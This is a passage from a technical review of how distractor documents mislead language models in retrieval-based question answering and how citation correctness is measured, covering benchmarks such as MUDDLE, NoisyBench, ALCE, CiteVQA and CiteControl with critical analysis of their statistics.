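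That figure probably overstates the certainty. The set of four hard negatives includes the two used in the smaller set, so the tests at the two sizes are not independent. Questions about the same source also share its hard negatives, and some sources have as many as 17 questions, so one troublesome document could cause several errors. Luo and colleagues base their main claim on gpt-5-mini because its scores varied most between conditions, and choosing a model for that reason makes a chance difference more likely to look significant. Averaged over all three models, hard negatives lowered scores by 1.1 points more than random distractors did at two documents and by 1.7 points more at four.

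#### What else differs between the conditions

The inputs are only approximately matched in length. The median input with two hard negatives has 278,316 characters, compared with 250,677 for two random distractors. With four of each, the medians are 382,850 and 362,197. The difference in length is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Going from two random distractors to four adds about 111,500 characters to the median input and lowers gpt-5-mini's score by 1.9 points. At that rate, the extra 20,700 characters in the inputs with four hard negatives would lower the score by about a third of a point, and the gap is 4.1 points.

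Position also varies between conditions, because a random number generator places the source document separately for each combination of question and condition. All three models receive the same arrangement, but a question's source may be near the start among hard negatives and near the end among random distractors. Over 270 questions this should roughly even out, though it adds noise to the paired differences.

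Each model also answered each question only once per condition, so any question that gpt-5-mini would get right half the time was scored as either right or wrong. Repeated runs would give a steadier estimate of a difference this small.

The most important limitation is that the scores combine distraction with excess caution. Among four similar financial reports, a model may copy a figure from the wrong one, or it may reply "Not answerable" because it is unsure which report the question means. The judge marks both replies wrong. Errors from excess caution can be common. When Mazuryk and colleagues switched to a prompt that let models say they were unsure, accuracy with only the gold document fell by 3 to 11 points in all five models. Counting refusals separately in each of MUDDLE's conditions would show whether hard negatives lead models to give wrong answers or to decline to answer.

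## How distractors mislead models that reason at length

In MUDDLE, four hard negatives lowered accuracy by about six points at most. NoisyBench, a benchmark from January 2026, reports drops of around 50 points for Gemini-2.5-Pro on two sets of multi-hop questions. It tests reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. These steps can help a model combine documents, but they can also make a distractor more harmful, because later steps build on earlier mistakes.

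### How one wrong step spreads

*HyperProve* (2026), which describes a search system for multi-hop questions, gives an example from MuSiQue in which the correct chain runs from California to Samuel Brannan, then to Sacramento and Rio Linda. The system got California right but then accepted a different person, Francis J. Banfield, without good evidence. Its next search used his name and led to New York City, and then to its final answer, New Jersey. Each later step was consistent with the one before it, so only a comparison with the original question would have exposed the mistake.

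*THOR* (2026) calls this error accumulation. Its example is the question of which university the author of *The Hobbit* attended. If a model starts by confusing the book's author with someone connected to the film, its later steps may be accurate but about the wrong person.

A model can also start correctly and then get lost. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) prints one model's reasoning about the highest city in the state where Dell ranks sixth by revenue. The model quickly identifies the state as Texas, then works through paragraphs about Tennessee, Oklahoma, Lake Superior and towns in New York and Florida, often calling them irrelevant. It comes across Fort Davis, the correct answer, but expresses doubt that a town counts as a city. It finally answers Austin, because Dell has its headquarters there. Much of the reasoning went into checking the irrelevant paragraphs, although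 they did not supply the wrong answer.

In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) measured how often models wander like this in 1,080 answers from six reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They marked an answer as overthinking if it included unnecessary details or kept returning to the same fact. Depending on the model, 12.0% to 41.3% of answers on HotpotQA and 36.7% to 61.7% on MuSiQue were marked as overthinking.

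Answers were wrong more often when irrelevant steps came early in the reasoning than when they came at the end, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that early ones are more disruptive. But part of the difference comes from their definitions, because an answer counts as "trailing" only if the model has already completed every necessary step, while an "early" answer may have missed some.

When a model searches for its own documents, a wrong step also affects what it reads next. Astaraki, Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, tested eleven models on chemistry questions and looked for what they call distractor latches, in which the search settles on a similar but wrong family of compounds and keeps returning to it. Accuracy was 30.9% in runs with a latch and 84.8% in runs without one. Latch rates ranged from 11.1% for GPT-5 to 24.2% for Mistral Large. The 54-point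 gap overstates the effect of the distractors themselves, because latches may be more common on hard questions, and a search that stays on the wrong compounds may never find the right evidence.

Documents can also interrupt reasoning that was going well. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) reports that models given documents often abandoned a workable line of reasoning based on memory, then failed to build a reliable one from the documents.

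### NoisyBench

NoisyBench adds distractors to eleven existing tests, covering question answering, reasoning, alignment and the use of tools. The three question-answering sets are MuSiQue, MultiHop-RAG, which has multi-hop questions for retrieval systems, and SealQA, which is for models that use web search. Every question appears in four conditions:

- without distractors
- with random documents, drawn from a long-context version of HotpotQA
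- with random chat history, drawn from real conversations between people and chatbots
- with hard negatives

For the question-answering sets, Lee, Jo and colleagues used the hard negatives from the original benchmarks. For the other sets, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote long documents that seemed relevant to the question but did not help answer it. A language model then checked that each document left the correct answer unchanged and did not state or imply that answer. This filtering removed 2.7% of the samples and left 2,766 questions in each condition.

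The researchers tested seven reasoning models from 2025, placing the distractors before the question. Instead of ordinary accuracy they used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a question and c are correct, its score is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. They set k to 8 for benchmarks that had no such measure of their own, which should include MuSiQue, since its original measure is F1. The table gives the scores in per cent for the two multi-hop sets.

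| Model | MultiHop-RAG, no distractors | Random documents | Hard negatives | MuSiQue, no distractors | Random documents | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.0 | 74.0 | 31.0 | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
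| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 65.0 | 60.0 | 28.0 | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.0 | 71.0 | 26.0 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 75.8 | 66.0 | 29.0 | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 |

With hard negatives, Gemini-2.5-Pro lost 51 points on MultiHop-RAG, while gpt-oss-120b lost fewer than 5. On SealQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell only from 65.6 to 64.0, but gpt-oss-120b fell from 60.4 to 37.6. These results don't show that either model is generally more resistant to distractors.

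Random text also lowered scores, though by less on average. Across the seven models, random documents lowered the average score by about 8 points on MultiHop-RAG and 9 on MuSiQue, and chat history lowered it by about 7 and 10 points, respectively. In MUDDLE, random distractors lowered scores much less.

#### Similarity and longer reasoning

Lee, Jo and colleagues grouped question-distractor pairs by how similar the question's embedding was to the distractor's. In the more similar groups, models reasoned for longer and answered less accurately. Longer distractors did not lead to longer answers, so the extra reasoning was not just a response to having more text to read. But the groups combine all three types of distractor, and hard negatives probably make up most of the distractors in the more similar groups, so the trend may partly repeat the comparison between random text and hard negatives.

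In a separate analysis, the researchers generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared their accuracy. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on MuSiQue and on a tool-use benchmark set in a shop, but less accurate on two other benchmarks. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark tested. Because the researchers compared answers to the same question, differences in question difficulty alone can't explain the result.

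This still does not prove that longer reasoning causes mistakes. A model that has lost track of the evidence may write more because it is confused. A better test would fix the amount of reasoning in advance and give the model the same documents each time. In Astaraki and colleagues' chemistry experiments, models that kept searching after they had enough evidence were right 73.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% for those that stopped at a suitable point. The extra searches took time but barely reduced accuracy, although searching again is not the same as reasoning for longer about a fixed set of documents.

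#### Tools, attention and model size

Lee, Jo and colleagues gave models tools such as a retriever and a calculator. When there were no distractors, the resulting agents did better than the plain models, but they did worse with each type of distractor. The researchers suggest that agents rely too readily on the output of their tools and carry early mistakes into later plans, but they did not test these causes separately.

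They also measured attention in Qwen3-4B-Thinking on simple arithmetic problems containing irrelevant sentences. One problem mentions a cat and a dog, then adds the probability that they have certain weights. Attention to the irrelevant text was much higher when the model answered incorrectly. This may have caused the errors, or it may be a sign that the reasoning had already gone wrong. The arithmetic problems are also much simpler than questions about a set of documents.

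In tests of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, larger models handled distractors better, up to a point. The clearest improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the 14 and 32 billion models performed almost identically.

### Problems with the NoisyBench results

*Lost in the Noise* does not state whether the gold passages were still in the prompt when the researchers added hard negatives. Without them, a drop would be unsurprising, because the model would have to answer from memory while reading misleading text. Two printed examples suggest that the gold passages stayed, though they are not enough to confirm this for thousands of prompts. The Dell transcript mentions both the company's rank in Texas and the elevation of Fort Davis. A SealQA example asks who has won the Grammy for album of the year most often, and its supposed hard negatives include a passage that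 looks like the answer, naming Serban Ghenea, a sound engineer, as the most frequent winner "in this category".

The MultiHop-RAG scores are another reason for caution. With hard negatives, five of the seven models scored between 26 and 33, although they range from a small distilled Llama to Gemini-2.5-Pro. The other two, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, scored 63.3 and 72.4, and they are the only models that the researchers ran through the outside provider Together AI. The split could be a coincidence, but it is also consistent with the two groups having received different inputs. DeepSeek-R1 is also the only model that scored lower on this set with random documents than with hard negatives, by 22 points. The paper does not explain either pattern.

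The scores for Qwen3-30B also differ between two parts of the paper. In the main results, the model scores 28.0 on MultiHop-RAG and 22.2 on MuSiQue with hard negatives. In the table of training experiments, the untrained model scores 61.0 and 46.5. The model's name in the second table lacks "Thinking-2507", so it may be an earlier version, but according to the appendix, the training experiments used Thinking-2507. The distilled Llama has the same scores in both tables. Qwen3-30B scored 65.0 on MultiHop-RAG without distractors, so its score fell by either 37 points or only 4, depending on which table is right.

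The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from the distilled Llama, whose average over all eleven tests fell from 32.4 to 6.3. These are harmonic means:

harmonic mean = number of scores ÷ sum of (1 ÷ each score)

A harmonic mean gives very low scores a large influence. With hard negatives, the distilled Llama scored only 0.8 on a tool-use test, which sharply lowered its harmonic mean. The ordinary mean of the same eleven scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the drop is 29% with the ordinary mean and 38% with the harmonic mean.

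The paper also reports that random text lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 94.0 to 60.5. However, its table lists 60.5 as the score with hard negatives and 90.0 as the score with random documents.

### Why the drops are larger than in MUDDLE

Several differences between the benchmarks might explain why NoisyBench reports so much more damage than MUDDLE.

Distractor length does not explain this. Four hard negatives raise the median input in MUDDLE by about 267,000 characters, or roughly 65,000 tokens at four characters per token. Most of NoisyBench's distractors average more than 12,000 tokens, but nothing suggests that they approach 65,000. Lee, Jo and colleagues also mixed types of distractor while keeping the total length constant. The mixtures did more harm than any single type, so content matters even at a fixed length.

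The type of question probably explains only part of the gap. Each MUDDLE question has one source document, while multi-hop questions give an early mistake more chances to affect later steps. But multi-hop questions don't always lead to large drops. In Levy and colleagues' equal-length test on MuSiQue, the dataset's own distractors lowered Llama 3.1 70B's F1 by only 2 to 9 points, and gpt-oss-120b had only a small loss on MultiHop-RAG.

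Distractors that offer a rival answer could have a large effect. In the trivia experiment of Lee, Eo and colleagues, the small model Mistral-7B scored 71.4% when the distractors were passages for other questions and 41.6% when they stated a plausible wrong answer. The drop of about 30 points came from changing the distractors, although the order of the passages also varied. These distractors stated their wrong answers more firmly than the hedged ones that Amiraz and colleagues found most distracting among their generated passages.

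The NoisyBench paper does not report how many of its hard negatives name a wrong answer, or how often the models repeated one, so it is unclear whether rival answers explain the results. MUDDLE's hard negatives may also contain rival answers. For example, a similar financial report may give the same kind of figure for a different company.

A larger share of hard negatives is a less likely explanation. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) replaced easy or random distractors with hard ones in long inputs and found that much of the performance loss occurred when the first 10% of distractors were replaced. All the distractors in MUDDLE's hard-negative conditions are hard, so the models tested there should already show most of this loss.

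The models may account for some of the difference. MUDDLE used newer models and ran gpt-5-mini and gemini-3.5-flash with medium reasoning effort, while NoisyBench used high effort where possible. No model appears in both studies, so the data don't show how much of the difference comes from the models, their reasoning effort or the documents.

The scoring method could make the gap look larger or smaller. MUDDLE allowed one attempt per question. A model with a 20% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (pass@8). If a distractor reduces the chance per attempt to zero, single-attempt accuracy falls by 20 points and pass@8 falls by about 83. If a distractor instead reduces the chance per attempt from 80% to 40%, single-attempt accuracy falls by 40 points and pass@8 by less than 2. The number of correct attempts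 per question would show which of these happened in NoisyBench.

The existing data rule out length as the main explanation, but they can't confirm or rule out the others. A good next test would be to run one of MUDDLE's models on the same MuSiQue prompts, after confirming that the prompts contain the gold paragraphs. For now, the NoisyBench results are reasonable evidence that hard negatives can mislead reasoning models, but weak evidence of how much they reduce accuracy.

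### Rewarding a model for finding the useful text

Lee, Jo and colleagues also tried to train models to resist distractors. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct final answer, with a version that also rewards the model for finding useful text. They call the additional reward Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE).

During training, the model copies or paraphrases the useful information into a marked part of its response. A judge model compares this part with a reference text and gives a reward if they match. For many questions, the reference is a hint, written by a language model, that helps with the question without giving away the answer.

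An outcome reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-supported answer, and it gives two wrong answers the same score even when only one of them found the useful text. RARE scores those two wrong answers differently, which gives the model more information about which attempts were heading in the right direction. But RARE only checks that the useful text appears in the response, not that the model used it to reach the answer.

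The training data came from different sources than the benchmark and mixed examples with and without distractors. For comparison, the researchers also tried a prompt designed for working with many documents, as well as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers and references. The table reports arithmetic means of the scores on the three question-answering sets with hard negatives.

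| Method | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 26.5 | 18.4 | 48.3 |
| Prompting | 27.7 | 17.1 | 52.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.4 | 16.5 | 30.4 |
| Outcome reward | 27.4 | 36.1 | 51.4 |
| Outcome reward and RARE | 29.7 | 32.7 | 53.2 |

Fine-tuning made every model worse, which the researchers attribute to the models losing existing abilities. Reinforcement learning helped the distilled Llama most, raising its score on MuSiQue from 8.1 to 34.3 with the outcome reward alone.

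The paper's conclusion that adding RARE consistently beats the outcome reward holds for its averages over all eleven tests, but not for question answering with hard negatives. On those sets, RARE did better in only five of nine comparisons, and the overall means were 38.6 with RARE and 38.3 without it. Most of the improvement there therefore seems to come from reinforcement learning with noisy examples, not from the reward for finding useful text. For Qwen3-30B, the special prompt worked nearly as well as RARE and required no training.

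The largest improvement the paper reports for Qwen3-4B is also too high. The paper gives an average of 55.5 with random documents after training with RARE, a gain of 55%, but the harmonic mean of the eleven scores in that row is 44.7, which makes the gain 25%.

### Assessing documents before answering

Another approach is to remove distractors before the model answers. Lee, Eo and colleagues tested this with five open models. In the simplest version, a model reads each document separately and rates its relevance to the question from 0 to 5. The five highest-rated documents go into the prompt. Without these ratings, the prompt contains the first five documents in the original order.

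Giving each document one relevance rating raised the five models' average accuracy by 3.3 points on questions with conflicting web pages, 1.0 on questions about entities that share a name, and 2.7 on ordinary search questions. Rating each document three times, adding more kinds of assessment, or voting over several answers did not reliably raise accuracy further. Small ranking models also performed well, so a system may be able to get most of the benefit without calling a language model to rate the documents.

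The improvement came mainly from choosing better documents rather than ordering them better. On the conflicting web pages, Llama 3.1 70B gained 11.4 points when the prompt had room for three documents but only 2.1 when it had room for ten, because nearly all the documents then fit and there was little left to choose.

Assessment was less successful against convincing wrong answers. In the trivia experiment, a relevance rating raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 41.6% to 47.8%, and a rating of general usefulness raised it to 51.4%. Both are far below the 71.4% the model reached with passages from other questions and no assessment. A passage that states a wrong answer is relevant to the question, so a relevance rating gives little reason to remove it.

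On MuSiQue, relevance ratings raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 11.6% to 24.0%. Much of this gain may have come from adding missing evidence rather than removing distractors, because the first five paragraphs often won't include every gold paragraph. Rating paragraphs separately also has a weakness with multi-hop questions. In the bonobo example from HotpotQA, the paragraph about the animal may look irrelevant until the model knows which animal the reserve protects.

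Of the five models, only the distilled Llama, which also appears in NoisyBench, was a reasoning model. The Qwen3 models ran with reasoning switched off. Relevance ratings improved the distilled Llama's accuracy by 4.4 points on ordinary search questions. Its gains on the other two main benchmarks, 2.5 and 0.4 points, were too small to distinguish from chance.

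## Whether the cited source supports the answer

Filtering out distractors can help a model answer, but readers also need to know where to check the answer. Citation correctness means that the cited source supports the claim it is cited for. This is separate from answer accuracy. For example, if a model answers that Taipei 101 is the world's tallest building and cites a document that states this, the citation is correct even though the answer is wrong.

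Checking that the cited document exists doesn't show that it supports the answer. In a test with 20 numbered documents, any citation from 1 to 20 would pass that check, whatever the document contains. Even if the cited document supports the answer, the model may not have used it to reach that answer.

### What the model has to name

Benchmarks differ in how much of a source each citation covers. HotpotQA uses single sentences. The benchmark ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023), uses 100-word passages, partly because people can check a short passage more easily than a whole web page. *L-CiteEval* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses numbered chunks made of whole sentences, and *MMLongCite* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) numbers each image, video frame and text passage. *CiteVQA*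 (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the most demanding format, in which the model must give a page of a PDF and the coordinates of a box around the paragraph, table or figure it is citing.

A larger cited passage is more likely to contain the evidence, but it gives the reader more text to search. A model could even cite the whole input for every claim, so *LongCite* (2024) reports the average length of the cited text alongside the citation scores.

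### What counts as support

The usual definition of support comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call it Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. A statement s is attributable to the source passages P if a typical listener would agree with the sentence

"According to P, s."

The statement must first make sense without the conversation around it. In the paper's example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". Before applying the test, a rater expands the reply to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A passage that gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release date as November 1968 supports this, although the reader has to do the subtraction. The source P can also consist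 of several passages that support the statement only together.

Rashkin and colleagues had people apply the test in two stages. Raters first judged whether they could understand the reply without seeing its source. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported all the information in the reply. The researchers hid the source at first because raters who can see it tend to overlook unclear wording. A reply that changed even a slight detail counted as not fully attributable.

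AIS does not assess whether the source is true. The rating also depends on what the rater already knows. For example, three running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes support a total of 558 minutes for "The Lord of the Rings" only if the rater knows which three films make up the trilogy.

### Citation recall and precision

ALCE replaces the raters with an entailment model. The program treats each sentence of an answer as one claim. Let φ(X, s) be 1 if the model judges that the claim s follows from the passages X, joined together, and 0 if not. If a claim cites the set of passages C, then

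citation recall of s = φ(C, s), or 0 if C is empty

The recall of the whole answer is the average over its claims. Precision looks at one citation at a time. A citation c is irrelevant if it does not support the claim alone and the remaining citations support the claim without it:

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

A citation scores 1 if its claim has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it scores 0. The answer's precision is the average score of its citations.

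For example, suppose a model receives the Malfunkshun question from HotpotQA with three passages. Passage 1 names Andrew Wood as the frontman of Mother Love Bone and reports that he died days before "Apple" was due. Passage 2 names Wood as the singer of Malfunkshun. Passage 3 is a distractor about Pearl Jam that doesn't mention Wood. The model writes an answer with three claims and four citations.

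| Claim | Passages cited | Recall of the claim | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Wood was the frontman of Mother Love Bone. | 1 and 3 | 1 | passage 1: 1; passage 3: 0 |
| Wood died days before "Apple" was due. | 1 | 1 | passage 1: 1 |
| Wood had earlier sung with Malfunkshun. | 3 | 0 | passage 3: 0 |

Recall is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67, and precision is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. All three claims are true, the answer names the right band and every cited passage exists, but the claim that answers the question has no supporting citation. If the model had cited passage 2 for that claim, recall would be 1 and precision 0.75.

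Citation scores are useful only alongside a score for the answer. Gao and colleagues showed this with a trivial system that copies the first two sentences of the top search result and cites that result. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the system scored 98.7 on both citation recall and precision, but its answers contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT.

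A correct answer can also carry citations that don't support it. ChatGPT answered the ASQA questions without documents, and a search program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The answers were nearly as good as when ChatGPT had documents, containing 38.3% of the expected short answers, but citation recall fell from 73.6 to 26.7. The model is from 2023, but the measures are still in use. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts them to answers that cite images and video as well as text.

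### Partial support and the wrong subject

Distractors create two difficulties for these measures. The first is that a look-alike passage may support only part of a claim. Take the claim "Wood sang with Malfunkshun and later joined Mother Love Bone", and suppose passage 2 also mentions his later band. Passage 2 then supports the whole claim, and passage 1 supports only the second half. If the model cites both, ALCE's rule marks passage 1 as irrelevant, although a reader might find it useful. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes such a case among answers to ASQA questions. Gao and colleagues found that human raters agreed with ALCE on only 66.1% of the citations it marked as irrelevant.

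Partial support can also receive no credit. If a claim needs two passages and the model cites only one of them, it gets the same zero as if it had cited an unrelated page.

The other difficulty is a passage that makes the same claim about someone or something else. A company's annual report and a competitor's may both state that revenue rose by 12%. If the model answers a question about the company with "Revenue rose by 12%" and cites the competitor's report, ALCE's entailment model may accept the citation because it receives the sentence without the question. Under AIS, a rater would first add the company's name to the sentence and then reject the source.

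*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tests how easily similar-looking passages mislead automatic checks. For each sentence of an ASQA reference answer, the researchers mixed the question's own passages with the five passages from other questions that shared the most words with the sentence. A scorer succeeded if it ranked one of the question's own passages first. Word overlap succeeded 77.5% of the time, embedding comparison 93.4%, and an entailment model 58.5% on a smaller sample. The entailment model's low score may be partly because ASQA's sentences often combine several passages, so no single passage entails the whole sentence. The test assumes that a question's own passages are the right ones, which nobody checked by hand.

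### CiteVQA: the right answer with the right evidence

CiteVQA, released in May 2026, combines the answer and its source in one score. It has 1,897 questions about 711 English and Chinese PDFs, which average 40.6 pages. Of the questions, 52.0% come with a single document, 25.7% come with several documents of which one holds the evidence, and 22.3% have evidence spread over more than one document.

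The builders automated the whole process. A program split each page into elements such as paragraphs, tables and figures. Language model agents then collected related elements and wrote questions from templates based on real questions. The builders kept a question only if a strong model could answer it from the collected evidence and another model could not answer it closed-book. They then hid one element at a time and labelled it crucial if the model could no longer answer. Every question has at least one crucial element.

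Three measurements go into the score. A language model judge marks the answer from 0 to 5, and separately marks from 0 to 5 how well the cited regions support it. The program also calculates recall, the share of crucial elements that the model's boxes match. A box matches if the area it shares with the element is at least half of the area that the two cover together. Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA) is then

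SAA = 1 if answer ≥ 4 and (support ≥ 4 or recall ≥ 0.6); otherwise 0

The "or" means that a model can get credit for evidence outside the crucial elements if the judge finds it convincing.

The table shows eight of the 20 models that Ma and colleagues tested. The answer score is the average mark multiplied by 20. The page column shows how many of the pages with crucial evidence the model cited, as a share of the total.

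| Model | Answer score | Pages found (%) | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 86.1 | 87.9 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 84.5 | 91.8 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 83.4 | 59.0 |
| Seed2.0-Pro | 81.3 | 64.4 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (open) | 72.3 | 57.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 69.8 | 49.1 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open) | 76.5 | 45.3 | 18.3 |

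Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus score almost equally on answers alone, but their SAA scores differ by 58.5 points. No open model scored above 22.5 on SAA.

The answer score and SAA together give a minimum for how often a model answers correctly without adequate evidence. They don't give the exact share, because the answer score is an average mark. Qwen3.6-Plus averaged about 4.3 out of 5. If the judge gives whole marks, a wrong answer gets at most 3 and a right one at most 5, so at least 65% of its answers must have been right. Only 17.5% were both right and well supported, so the model answered at least 47% of the questions correctly without adequate evidence. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 9%.

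In one of its errors, GPT-5.4 found the right document but cited a table that only resembled the correct one. The question asked for the hourly rates of a technical lead and a programmer if a contract runs for all its optional extra years. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly, starting with $170 for the technical lead. But it drew the box around a different pricing table, in which the first-year rate is $145. A reader who followed the citation would conclude that the answer was wrong.

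#### How much of the gap is about drawing boxes

Few failures came from finding the right element but drawing an imprecise box around it. Ma and colleagues sorted the failed responses and found that, depending on the model, imprecise boxes accounted for only 1.0% to 5.0% of failures, while citations of the wrong page or element accounted for 34.8% to 51.7%. Most of the remaining failed responses had wrong answers. The page column in the table also suggests that imprecise boxes are not the main problem, since naming a page requires no drawing, and Qwen3.6-Plus still found only half of the pages it needed.

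Image quality explains some of the difference between models. The Gemini models received the original PDFs, while most open models received pages reduced to at most 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Halving the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B lowered its SAA from 22.5 to 11.8, but its answer score only from 72.3 to 66.8. Sharper pages might therefore raise the open models' scores considerably. Image quality would not explain the result for Qwen3.6-Plus, which received the pages at full resolution.

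The ranking may also favour Gemini slightly, because the builders used Gemini models to collect evidence, and a related model may tend to pick the same elements. On 200 responses, the judge's mean marks were within 0.16 points of those of human experts on the five-point scale, but close averages do not show that the judge and the experts agreed on individual answers.

Extra documents also lowered the answer score of the small Qwen3-VL-8B. On questions with one gold document among several, it scored 66.7 with the gold document alone and 53.3 with the full set.

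### Keeping track of which document is which

A model can cite the wrong document even when the question requires no reasoning, because it has to keep track of which document each fact came from. *Ref-Long* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability in isolation. In the hardest version of its main test, the model receives 24 numbered essays of about 1,000 tokens each. Every essay contains five planted sentences such as "The little penguin counted 7 ★", with numbers from 0 to 19. The model has to list all the essays that contain a particular number.

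GPT-4o, a 2024 model and the best of the 13 tested, produced exactly the right list in 19% of cases. On 50 of these tasks, two PhD students got 92% right, taking about two minutes per task, while GPT-4o got 14% right and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got none.

Exact match makes the models look worse than they are, because small error rates add up over 24 essays. GPT-4o's F1 was 75.4, so its lists were mostly right but rarely complete. It did much better with fewer documents, getting 85% of the lists right with eight essays instead of 24.

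The students had kept a running index of which numbers appeared in which essay. When Wu and colleagues told models to do the same, GPT-4o's exact-match score rose from 19% to 34%, but Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 4% to 1%. Training on answers with sentence-level references did not help LongCite-8B much, as it got 1% of the lists right even in the easiest version.

Tang and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 on tasks that included HotpotQA with up to 48,000 tokens of text. The open models answered almost as well as the closed ones but cited much less accurately, and Tang and colleagues suggest that the open models were answering from memory. A model that used the documents but lost track of their numbers would produce the same pattern, so low citation scores are weak evidence that a model ignored the documents. The benchmark's added text was also fairly easy to tell apart from the original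 material, because the builders removed passages that shared many names with it.

More recent models do much better when the sources are clearly numbered. Zhou and colleagues tested 28 models with up to 128,000 tokens of images, text or video. The table compares citation F1 with answer correctness on video questions and on questions that require several images, including 2WikiMultiHopQA questions with the paragraphs turned into images.

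| Model | Several images: citation F1 | Several images: answers | Video: citation F1 | Video: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.2 | 85.4 | 71.7 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0 | 85.9 | 71.8 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | 80.5 | 78.3 | 56.9 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (open) | 75.8 | 74.6 | 63.8 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (open) | 9.9 | 40.2 | 22.5 | 66.3 |

On the image questions, the stronger models cited about as well as they answered, and the open Qwen3.5-122B was not far behind Gemini. In CiteVQA, the same Qwen model had an SAA of only 14.8. The questions and scores differ, but the contrast suggests that open models struggle in CiteVQA in large part because they must locate a region on an exact page instead of giving the number of a labelled image. Video remains harder, perhaps because neighbouring frames look similar.

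### Right answers with incomplete citations

No citation can support a wrong answer, so averaging citation scores over all answers mixes two kinds of error. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) separates response failures, where the documents do not support the answer, from citation failures, where the answer is valid but its citations do not include all the evidence. In one example, the question is when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Document 2 identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and document 4 reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If a model gives this date but cites documents 3 and 4, that is a citation failure because document 2 is missing.

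Document 4 fully supports the sentence "There was a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004", but it contains no evidence that Kinshasa is the capital. Without that evidence, the reader can't tell that the sentence answers the question. A checker that only compares the answer with the cited text could miss this problem.

To avoid this problem, Buchmann and Gurevych used questions with known gold documents, so they needed no entailment model. Their benchmark, CiteControl, takes questions from four datasets and gives the model about 20 documents for each. RepliQA questions have one gold document that states the answer. BoolQ-M questions also have one, but the answer is only "yes" or "no". MuSiQue and NeoQA questions need several documents. NeoQA is based on invented news articles, and its questions include two-step chains and questions about the time between two events.

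The table gives the percentage of gold documents that the model cited, counting only questions it answered correctly. The researchers also limited the number of citations that count, so a model gains nothing by citing every document.

| Model | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6 | 99.9 | 80.5 | 91.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6 | 100 | 74.2 | 91.1 |
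| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2 | 98.8 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 14.1 | 8.6 |

All but the smallest models make few citation errors when there is only one gold document, but when there are several, even GPT-5.2 left out 13% of the MuSiQue evidence behind its correct answers. Including its wrong answers would have lowered its citation score to 80.2, so a tester who didn't separate them from the correct ones would blame citation for some errors that came from answering the question wrongly.

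#### Why models leave documents out

On the multi-document questions, most models cited too few documents and included some wrong ones. They usually cited the document that contains the final answer and missed the ones that lead to it. In the coup example, such a model would cite document 4 but not document 2.

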